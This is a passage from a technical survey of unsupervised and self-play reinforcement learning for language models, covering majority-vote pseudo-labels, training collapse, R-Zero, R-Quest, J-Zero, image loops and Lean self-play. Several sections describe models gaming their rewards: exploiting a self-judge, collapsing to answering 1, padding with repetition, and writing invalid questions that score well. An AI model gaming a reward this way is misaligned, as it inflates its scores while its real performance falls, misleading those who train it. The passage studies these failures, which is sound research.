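He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what voting does to a single question. They start from the same idealised update as Fu and colleagues, which multiplies the probability of each solution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. The reward $r$ is 1 for solutions that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. Before rescaling, the update therefore multiplies the probability of every majority solution by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves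 the others alone. If $p_k$ is the majority answer's share, then

$$p_{k+1}=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

This looks like the formula for filtering with a judge in the first section, but there the multiplier applied to the odds of a correct answer. Here it applies to the odds of the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the multiplier is 3, the majority answer starts at 40% and the runner-up at 35%:

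| | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 40% | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| Runner-up | 35% | 19% | 8% | 3% |

The reward rises identically whether the majority answer or the runner-up is correct. Accuracy rises from 40% to 95% in the first case and falls from 35% to 3% in the second.

He's team prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 under two assumptions. The first is that the majority answer never changes. The second, in the main statement, is that its share rises at every step. That alone isn't enough, since a share could keep rising towards 60% without ever passing it, and the proof in fact assumes that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one. If that fraction is $\eta$, then once the share is close to 1,

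$$1-p_{k+1}\;\approx\;\big[1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})\big]\,(1-p_k).$$

Each full update shrinks the remaining probability by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 3 in the example. The final model always gives the majority answer, and the solutions that lead to it keep their original proportions.

To check this, they trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 solutions per step. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the solutions rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

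However, the theorem can't explain a collapse like SRT's. If no majority answer ever changed, final accuracy would equal the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote. That is usually higher than its pass@1, so accuracy would rise and then plateau. The model can only end up answering 1 to every question if the majority answer to most questions changes.

Majority answers can also improve. He et al. report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.8% of problems right by majority vote over 1,024 samples before TTRL, and 68.1% with single answers afterwards. They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but Zuo et al. reported 68.1% for AMC, so the comparison is probably on AMC. Either way, the starting model's majority-vote accuracy didn't limit what it could reach through training. Learning from one question can change a model's answers to others, which the theorem doesn't account for.

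### More votes do not correct a wrong majority

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong majority labels. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance. More votes reduce only the second kind of error. On a question with two possible answers, if a model is right 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 27% of the time with 9 votes and about 5% of the time with 65. If the model is right only 40% of the time, going from 9 to 65 votes raises the chance of a wrong label from 73% to 95%.

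More votes per question can even make training collapse sooner. In He's experiments, runs with 32 votes per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data.

Luck matters most at the start, because training reinforces an answer that takes an early lead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models this as a race between the leading answers and finds that the outcome stays random even when each update is small.

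### Five rewards and their failures

He et al. also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Ending in the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
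| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token predictions | Repetitive text |

Scoring a text by its total probability favors short answers, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities and every extra token lowers it. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this advantage but rewards padding. If a solution has an average log-probability of −0.5 and the model adds an equally long stretch of almost certain repetition, the average rises to about −0.25.

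Rewarding agreement with the majority answer at first worked as well as training on the true answers, or better. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning mostly affected the timing of this collapse. A penalty on KL divergence delayed it by only about 40 steps. With the most stable combination of settings, it came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

They conclude that collapse is inevitable with rewards of this kind. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since some runs ended without collapsing. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on the reasoning of a much stronger one, more than 80% of the rewards were accurate throughout the run. These runs don't disprove the conclusion, though, because they might have collapsed if training had continued.

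A self-judge worked better on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and where checking an expression is much easier than finding one. The model reached much higher accuracy by judging its own expressions than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Its verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. However, the untuned base model needed the right judging prompt, and the method failed with another one.

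### What happens to individual problems

Average accuracy does not show how training affects individual problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. After each pass, they checked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token. Two answers changed from wrong to correct, and one changed from correct to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model grew more confident in the answer it already had.

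*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem during TTRL. The model could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, newly learned 0.7%, and got worse at 21.6%. The losses depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of problems, while the stronger Qwen3-4B got worse at 0.8%. Llama's pass@1 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because its gains on other problems were larger.

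The 0.7% figure can be consistent with TTRL's large gains over the starting model's majority vote, despite the apparent conflict, if most of the gain comes from problems that the model sometimes solved but usually got wrong. Learning to solve those problems reliably isn't a new ability in Lin's sense, but it can still raise pass@1 a great deal.

Many of the problems that Llama got worse at had started with a correct majority answer. Among the MATH-500 problems that it got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the final third of training. Few problems recovered after that. Lin's team suggest watching the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate peaks early and falls before accuracy does. Measuring it doesn't require the true answers, but a low flip rate can also mean that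 the model has settled on correct ones.

Three changes to TTRL together raised Llama's average over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 57.6% to 59.7%. The modified method uses the flip rate to reduce rewards on unstable problems, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and skips many updates on problems where a once-contested answer has become dominant.

### How training on wrong answers can help

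Training on wrong majority answers can still make a model better at other problems. He and colleagues took six problems on which the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong, and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to correct. These two problems were a favourable choice, though, because they were the same two that the model had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly, and its most confident solutions to them were already mostly right.

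A second, more convincing experiment used 32 DAPO problems on which more than 40% of the model's answers agreed on the same wrong answer, and trained the model on the majority vote. After 100 steps, none of the labels were correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had still risen.

Along with the particular wrong answers, the model probably learns a general tendency to commit to its leading answer, which would explain the gain. On a new problem where the correct answer leads with 40%, this tendency could raise its share to 67%. Some of the gain may also come from learning the required answer format.

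*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies the same puzzle over whole batches of problems by examining whether the errors in the votes share a component. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they should largely cancel when training averages over a batch, leaving the part of the signal common to voting and true answers. A shared error, such as a preference for the answer 1, would add up. Wrong labels could therefore do little harm early in training but much more later on, once the errors have become similar.

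### Sharpening and new knowledge

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), Huang, Block and colleagues ask how a model can improve without outside feedback, given that it can't create information it doesn't have. They answer that a model may contain knowledge that is hard to extract by ordinary sampling. They define sharpening as training the model to give the responses that already score highest on some measure of its own confidence.

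Greedy decoding can miss a model's most probable response. Suppose a model starts with the word A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each complete response starting with A has a probability of 6%. It starts with B the other 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, so the response starting with B is the most probable, at 40%. Greedy decoding picks A first and misses it. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient method is believed to exist.

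For their theorems, the Huang team use the log-probability of the whole response as the measure of confidence. Let $y^*(x)$ be the original model's most probable response to $x$. A new model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\;\ge\;1-\epsilon.$$

In words, it gives that response with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions. The cost depends on coverage,

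$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the quantity $\kappa_0$ in Fu and colleagues' theorem. Suppose a method can only sample responses and read off their probabilities. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, there are cases in which any such method needs at least $C\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ samples, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many samples.

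Rejection sampling on the model's own probabilities comes close to this limit. With $n$ questions and about $N$ responses to each, the share of questions on which the result isn't sharpened is at most roughly

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\delta\,n}+\frac{C}{N}.$$

More questions reduce the first term, and more responses per question reduce the second. The proof assumes that training can represent the filtered responses exactly. Reinforcement learning has a similar guarantee, but it also requires a clear margin between the best response and the next best. In favourable cases, reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on $C$.

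Voting has an easier target because it pools all solutions that reach the same final answer. Even if each solution is extremely unlikely, the answer they reach may turn up in about 20% of attempts.

In experiments across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat greedy decoding. Confidence was therefore often a useful guide, though the most confident response may still be wrong.

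Training on majority answers can improve a model without adding new information. A model that has learned the rules of algebra already has what it needs to solve many equations it gets wrong, and applying those rules better can change which answer wins the vote. TTRL's gains over the initial vote are consistent with this. But voting can't supply a missing fact or separate true claims from false ones that the model holds with equal confidence.

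### Small training sets and early stopping

Voting appears safe mainly when the training set is small. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The KL divergence from the starting model was only about half as large with 32 problems as with 512. TTRL usually trains on small sets, which may be why it has a better record than SRT on DAPO. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 rose and then levelled off.

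Small training sets are probably safer because the model can learn a consistent answer to each question separately. Once all the solutions to a question agree, they earn the same reward, so none scores above the average and the question stops changing the model. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the solutions still disagree, and a shortcut that produces agreement across many questions then earns more reward. Rewarding the majority answer is safe mainly when there is little to train on, which limits its use for large-scale self-improvement.

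For larger sets, Shafayat and colleagues tried three precautions:

- Early stopping needs some true answers, but not many. Holding back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find the peak, which came at nearly the same step on every test.
- Fixed labels come from the original model's votes and never change during training. They gave about the same accuracy as SRT and much more stable training. A model that always answers 1 then earns a reward only where the original model's majority answer was 1, so the shortcut no longer pays.
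- Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the data and matched training on the true answers to the whole set. Choosing the problems by the size of the majority needed no true answers.

The last result fits with *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. That paper uses a tool to verify solutions and gives the verified ones more weight in the vote, which adds outside information as well as removing bad labels.

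Even with fixed labels, accuracy can still collapse if training goes on too long. When He et al. made 1,024 updates on a single batch of solutions with fixed rewards, the majority reward reached its maximum and accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero.

Another option is a bonus for varied answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model that had already collapsed needed a larger bonus to recover than a healthy one needed to avoid collapse. Adding the bonus early is therefore better than waiting for accuracy to fall.

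### Time to collapse as a measure of the starting model

If models collapse sooner when their confidence is a poor guide to correctness, the timing of collapse may indicate how good a guide the starting model's confidence was. He et al. define the model collapse step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions that receive the same reward they would if scored against the true answer. It can fall this low because a collapsed model rewards every solution even though almost all of them are wrong.

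Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than pass@k did and, unlike pass@k, isn't inflated by lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

A developer could use this to choose a model before paying for a full training run. Deliberately unstable settings made the models collapse after 14 to 195 steps, and the comparison took 1.2 billion tokens instead of 6.7 billion. But the seven results fall into two groups, at 14 to 22 steps and 112 to 195 steps, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between the groups.

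Measuring the collapse step as defined requires true answers, because the team's definition of reward accuracy compares each reward with the true one. The team nevertheless list needing no true answers among its advantages. A sudden jump in the majority reward might signal collapse without them, since it coincided with collapse in SRT, but it can also mean that the model has learned to solve the problems consistently.

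## R-Zero: training on questions the model writes itself

Majority voting removes the need for an answer key, but the loop still needs problems. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model to write mathematics questions and another to answer them, without any outside questions or answers. Scores rose for three rounds, but in longer runs in 2026 they then fell, in one case to far below the original model's score.

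### How the two roles take turns

The questioner trains first, while the solver stays frozen. A fixed prompt asks the questioner for an original competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver attempts each problem ten times, and $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that end in the most common answer. The questioner's reward is

$$r=\max\Big(0,\;\;1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|\;-\;\frac{|C|}{B}\Big).$$

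The first part is 1 when five of the ten attempts agree, 0.6 when seven agree and 0 when all ten do. The second part penalises repetition. $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, and $C$ is the group of similarly worded questions that includes this one. The grouping uses BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share.

The questioner trains for five steps, then writes 8,000 problems with its weights frozen. The solver attempts each problem ten times, and the loop keeps those on which three to seven attempts agree. The solver then trains on the kept problems for 15 steps, with the majority answer to each as the pseudo-label, before the next round begins.

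Huang's team justify the target of one half with a result from earlier work. If $S$ is the solver and $S^*$ is the ideal model for the training reward, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,S^*)\;\ge\;\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{2\beta^2},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The right side is largest at $\hat p=1/2$, so questions that split the solver evenly leave the most room for training to change it. But $S^*$ is ideal only at matching the majority answer, so the bound measures how far training could move the solver, not how much better it would become.

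### Three good rounds

| Average score on seven mathematics benchmarks (%) | Base model | Trained on an untrained questioner's problems | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

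The 4B Qwen model gained 6.5 points, 5.5 of them in the first round. Huang's team also report a gain of 7.5 points on general reasoning, although all the training questions were mathematical. The 4B model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through R-Zero before training on labelled problems than when it trained on those problems alone.

Meanwhile, the pseudo-labels became less accurate. Huang, Yu and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o's answers and estimated that 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Gemini covered one more round and gave lower figures. The table below shows the Gemini figures for the 4B model and for a version in which a single model plays both roles.

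| Round | Score, separate models | Correct labels (%) | Score, one shared model | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

Separate models kept improving for two more rounds than the shared one. Larger models also lasted longer, but they declined eventually as well.

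Huang's team doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline, because it does not start at the same label accuracy in every model. A 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, and the 4B model peaked at 48.8%. However, these figures come from each model's best round. In the next round, when scores fell, the gap was much smaller, with 53.4% and 42.2% of labels correct. The team suggest that a loss of diversity, as in model collapse, may matter more.

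R-Zero also concludes that the questions were getting harder, because the first-round solver's answers matched GPT-4o's on 59% of first-round questions but only 47% of third-round ones. Agreement would also fall if more of the later questions had no correct answer.

### Ten and fifteen rounds

Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions* (October 2026). The average score peaked at 49.10 in round 3 and fell to 34.60 by round 10, 11.57 points below the base model. Their peak nearly matches the original, but they measured the base model at 46.17 instead of 42.58. By their measurements, R-Zero's best gain was only 2.9 points, so the size of the original improvement depends a lot on how one tests the base model.

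Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a version of R-Zero on the same base model for 15 rounds. They used the MATH dataset and rewarded answers that matched the correct answer rather than the majority answer.

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 (%) | 41.6 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 28.9 |
| Pass@8 (%) | 73.8 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 55.6 |
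| Distinct correct solutions per problem, in eight attempts | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 1.41 |

The run didn't use pseudo-labels, so wrong ones can't explain this decline. Sharpening alone can't explain it either, because the model lost accuracy as well as coverage. Earlier experiments found no loss of pass@k when the training data was filtered using true answers, but those loops ran for only a few rounds, and in this run pass@8 was still rising in round 4.

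### Invalid and repeated questions

To find out what was going wrong, Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol examine 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. In a larger set of invalid questions, 29% contradicted themselves, 28% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% left out necessary information.

R-Zero's reward encourages flawed questions. Suppose the questioner asks for the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 8. No such triangle exists, but the solver might answer 6 in half its attempts, as if the sides were 3, 4 and 5, and give other answers in the rest. The question would then earn the full reward, apart from any penalty for repetition, while a sound question that the solver always answers correctly would earn nothing.

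The consistency filter has the same flaw. It removes questions with very low agreement, which are often ambiguous, and Huang's team expected this to improve quality. But it also removes valid questions on which the solver's answers agree too often. In round 5 it reduced the valid share from 39.5% to 27.6%, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Since an invalid question has no correct answer, at most 28% of that round's pseudo-labels could have been right by this standard.

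Li's team tested whether invalid questions do harm by training Qwen3-4B-Base separately on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in the first set, and in the second GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The two models did about equally well at first, but the final scores were 46.54 with the invalid questions and 49.91 with the repaired ones. This is fairly good evidence that invalid questions cause some of the damage, but weaker evidence of how much, because a far stronger model rewrote the questions and may have improved them in other ways.

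The questions were also repetitive. Three problem types made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 filtered questions from round 5. The penalty didn't detect this because it relies on BLEU, which compares wording, and questions with the same mathematics can differ in wording, notation or numbers. BLEU split the most common type into 22 groups. If a type fills 20% of a batch, each of its questions should lose 0.2 of its reward, but each loses less than 0.01 if BLEU splits them evenly into 22 groups.

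### R-Quest

Li's team propose R-Quest, which keeps R-Zero's loop and adds a test for each problem. R-Quest first teaches the solver to recognise invalid questions. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled 1,943 training questions taken from earlier R-Zero runs, and the base model trained on them for 15 steps. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or for correctly calling a question invalid, and −0.5 for rejecting a valid one.

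During the loop, the solver judges each new question nine times. Let $u$ be the share of verdicts that call it invalid, and $s$ the share of the majority answer when the solver then tries to solve it. The questioner's reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\tfrac12-u & \text{if } u>\tfrac12,\\[2pt] g\,\min(s,\,1-s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The factor $g$ is 1 for a new type of problem and 0 for a repeated one. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch, and $g$ is 0 if any of them is the same type. If a fraction $p$ of the batch is of that type, $g$ is 1 with a probability of about $(1-p)^8$. That is 43% for a type that makes up a tenth of the batch and 6% for one that makes up three tenths.

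R-Quest stayed above R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds and reached its highest score, 51.92, in the last round. Preparation alone raised the base model by only 0.9 points. The validity test mattered more than the novelty test for lasting gains. Without the validity test, the model collapsed in the later rounds, whereas without the novelty test it declined slightly and stayed above the base model.

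The solver also became better at judging questions during the loop. By round 10, it rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set from R-Zero. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 73%, so it must also have rejected about 40% of the valid ones. Such a strict filter is acceptable when the questioner can write more questions, and at least 94.5% of R-Quest's new questions were valid from round 4 onwards.

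A stricter check for repetition, which compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, produced more varied questions but lower scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar problems.

Even valid questions can get wrong labels. In round 10, the majority answer was right on 55% of R-Quest's valid questions and 2% of R-Zero's, so by then R-Zero's solver was failing even on valid questions.

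R-Quest makes no further calls to GPT-5.6-Sol once the loop starts, but 10% of each round's training data still comes from the set GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. Its ten rounds therefore show that a small amount of outside information can sustain a loop for longer, not that a model can on its own maintain the quality of its questions.

### Learnable information gain

GPT-5.6-Sol is an expensive way to find out that a loop is failing. In September 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues proposed a cheaper warning sign, learnable information gain, which measures how much new text a round contains compared with the previous one. They fine-tune a small language model, Pythia-160M, on the questions and answers from round $t-1$. If $M_{t-1}$ is this small model, its average surprise at a text $x$ is

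$$\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{k}\log M_{t-1}(x_k\mid x_{<k}),$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens. The information gain of round $t$ is the average surprise at its data $D_t$ minus the average surprise at the previous round's data:

$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1}).$$

If the small model fitted the previous round's distribution $P_{t-1}$ exactly, this would equal

$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1}),$$

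where $H$ is entropy. The gain is zero when two rounds have the same distribution, but it can also be zero when they don't. Suppose round $t-1$ contains four types of problem in equal numbers and round $t$ contains only two of them. The KL term is then one bit and entropy falls by one bit, so the two cancel. That is reasonable for a measure of novelty, since the second round contains nothing new, but it means that $C_t$ can't distinguish a loop that repeats itself from one that is narrowing.

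In the 15-round run, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Accuracy had already dropped 4.7 points from its peak by round 8, but Wang's team dates the start of the decline to round 9, which would make the warning six rounds early. Across six self-improvement methods, including STaR and R-Zero, the gain fell below the warning threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Reward variance, entropy and two measures of text diversity gave no clear warning in the 15-round run.

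The stopping rule ends training once $C_t$ is below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. Across the six runs, it raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the average from stopping each run at its best round. Unlike Shafayat and colleagues' early stopping, this rule doesn't require known answers.

A high gain is less informative than a low one. Garbled or contradictory questions are also hard to predict, so a questioner that wrote more of them could keep $C_t$ high while the training data got worse. The measure also compares each round only with the one before it, so a loop that alternated between two sets of questions would appear to learn something new every round.

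The rule preserves gains but doesn't extend them. To improve the model further, Wang's team added problems from public mathematics collections, chosen to resemble those the model got wrong. They used only the questions and let the model supply the answers, which still raised the average score from 53.6 to 55.7. The loop had evidently run short of useful questions while the model could still learn from its own answers.

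### J-Zero and decomposition

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) extended the loop to open-ended requests, for which votes don't work. A judge scores the solver's answers, the solver trains to raise its scores, and the questioner trains to write tasks on which the solver scores badly. The judge also trains, on pairs of answers whose ranking the method assumes in advance rather than taking from the judge. This is meant to keep the judge from reinforcing its own biases.

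In half of these pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the questioner's, because only the solver is trained to answer questions. The other half use decomposition, with a citation to Christiano and colleagues' iterated amplification. The questioner splits a task into subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the questioner combines the results. The method assumes that this combined answer is better than the solver's direct answer to the same task.

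When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers, the combined answer won 21.1% of the time in round 1 and less than half the time through round 3. From round 4 it won more often than it lost, and in later rounds it won about 70% to 80% of comparisons. The solver's answer beat the questioner's 88% of the time at the start and about 66% at the end.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing amplification by decomposition. In Christiano and colleagues' proposal, a human splits the task and combines the answers, so a weak X does little harm. In J-Zero a weak model does both, and it can lose information or introduce mistakes at either step. Chu's team think decomposition starts to help once the solver can reliably answer the subtasks. If the combined answers were longer, the usual bias towards longer answers wasn't enough for them to win in the early rounds.

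With equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, only about 55% of the judge's first-round labels were right. Surprisingly, the wrong labels did little harm. For the first three rounds, J-Zero did about as well as a version with a frozen judge. The frozen version then levelled off, while J-Zero improved through round 10.

| Qwen3-4B-Base, best round | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
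|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero without decomposition | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Decomposition added 1.2 points on checkable tasks and 2.1 on open-ended ones, so it helped overall despite the bad start. A developer could probably do better by leaving these pairs out until the combined answers start to win, but would need an independent judge to find that point.

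Most of J-Zero's improvement came with the frozen judge, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2. J-Zero, like R-Quest, therefore began with outside information about what makes an answer good. The combined answers also affected the solver only through the judge, whereas amplification would train the solver on them directly.

### Loops with images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, give some evidence on whether new material can keep a self-improvement loop going. In *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), the model makes its own images. A proposer describes a scene and writes an easy and a hard question about it, a coder writes a program that draws the scene, and a solver answers the questions. The easy question tests whether the drawing matches the description, and majority voting labels the hard one. The 4B model's average score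 rose from 50.2 to 53.5 in the first round, then was 52.8 after the second and 53.4 after the third. The score didn't collapse or improve after the first round, but three rounds are too few for a comparison with R-Zero's later decline.

In *RemoteZero*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to find places in aerial photographs that suit a request, such as a landing site for an emergency evacuation. The model draws a box, and a frozen copy from the previous round judges whether that part of the image fits the request. Accuracy on test images rose in all six rounds, from 63.2% to 71.3%, but the last round added only half a percentage point.

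This loop may have lasted longer because judging a box is much easier than drawing one. The verifier gave correct boxes an average probability of 86%, compared with 35% for shifted boxes and 9% for boxes without the target. The requests also came from an existing dataset, so the model couldn't fill its training set with invalid ones. In addition, a separate verifier trained the first version of the model.

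Yao and colleagues doubled the number of requests at each stage instead of reusing a fixed set, and the gains stayed large in the later stages. They conclude that the plateau came mainly from limited data. But they drew the growing set from the same dataset, so the experiment probably shows that more requests help, not that a model that has already plateaued will start to improve again.

A program that writes the question and computes the answer can avoid both invalid questions and wrong labels. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a model convert each image into a structured record, such as a table of the values in a chart. Fixed templates then turned the record into questions with computed answers, and the model checked each fact that an answer relied on. Human raters found 94% of these answers correct, compared with 76%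 of majority-vote labels. With the same images in every round, the 2B model's gain over its starting score grew from 3.2 points after one round to 3.8 after three.

The model can still misread an image, and people have to write the templates, which limits the kinds of question the loop can generate. In mathematics, a questioner can pose problems more freely because the proof checker Lean can check every solution.

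## Loops with an exact checker: Lean proofs and programming tasks

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, so a model can't earn a reward with a convincing but incorrect proof. Lean also removes most of the incentive behind R-Zero's invalid questions, because a false statement has no proof and earns the questioner nothing. Useless theorems can still get through, such as those with contradictory premises, from which any conclusion follows.

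The 15-round version of R-Zero in the previous section rewarded true answers and still lost a third of its peak accuracy, so wrong labels and invalid questions can't be the whole problem. Experiments with Lean and programming tasks help explain why a reliable reward isn't enough.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. Their method uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which DeepSeek had already trained extensively on Lean. The copies serve as a solver, a questioner, and a guide that scores the questioner's problems. The solver and questioner keep training, while the guide stays frozen.

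Each round has four steps:

1. For each target problem that the solver has never solved, the questioner writes a related but easier theorem.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The questioner trains to write theorems that earn a higher reward.

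The questioner's reward is a product, $R = R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, then

$$R_{\text{solve}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s \text{ is in the top 30\% of the batch,}\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The guide rates how relevant the theorem is to its target ($r$, from 0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is ($c$, from 0 to 4) and whether it has redundant premises ($d$, 0 or 1):

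$$R_{\text{guide}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c\ge 3,\\ \max\big(0,\;r+(2-c)+(1-d)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide rates it relevant ($r=4$), simple and free of redundancy, the reward is $0.75\times 7=5.25$. An equally difficult theorem with a convoluted conclusion gets no reward. If the difficulty and guide scores were added instead of multiplied, the convoluted theorem could still get a reward for its difficulty alone.

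After 200 rounds and 6.3 million generated proofs, the 7B model had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671B prover solved in four attempts at each. The comparison is useful but favors the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on those same problems. Its score also could not fall, because it counted every target the model had ever solved. Bailey and colleagues also measured pass@8 on the targets, which rose steadily, so the model wasn't forgetting old proofs as it found new ones.

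To estimate where the loop would end, they fitted a curve to the cumulative share solved after $C$ generated proofs:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the initial share, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint of the curve and $B$ controls how quickly it rises. The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, 7% above that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning, where the solver trained only on the targets. The loop passed the ordinary method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

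This is good evidence that generated problems can prolong a loop, but the fitted curve still predicts a plateau with about a third of the targets unsolved. Some of those may be impossible to prove, since the dataset came from automatic translation into Lean and Bailey and colleagues relied on other models to remove false statements.

### What happened without the guide

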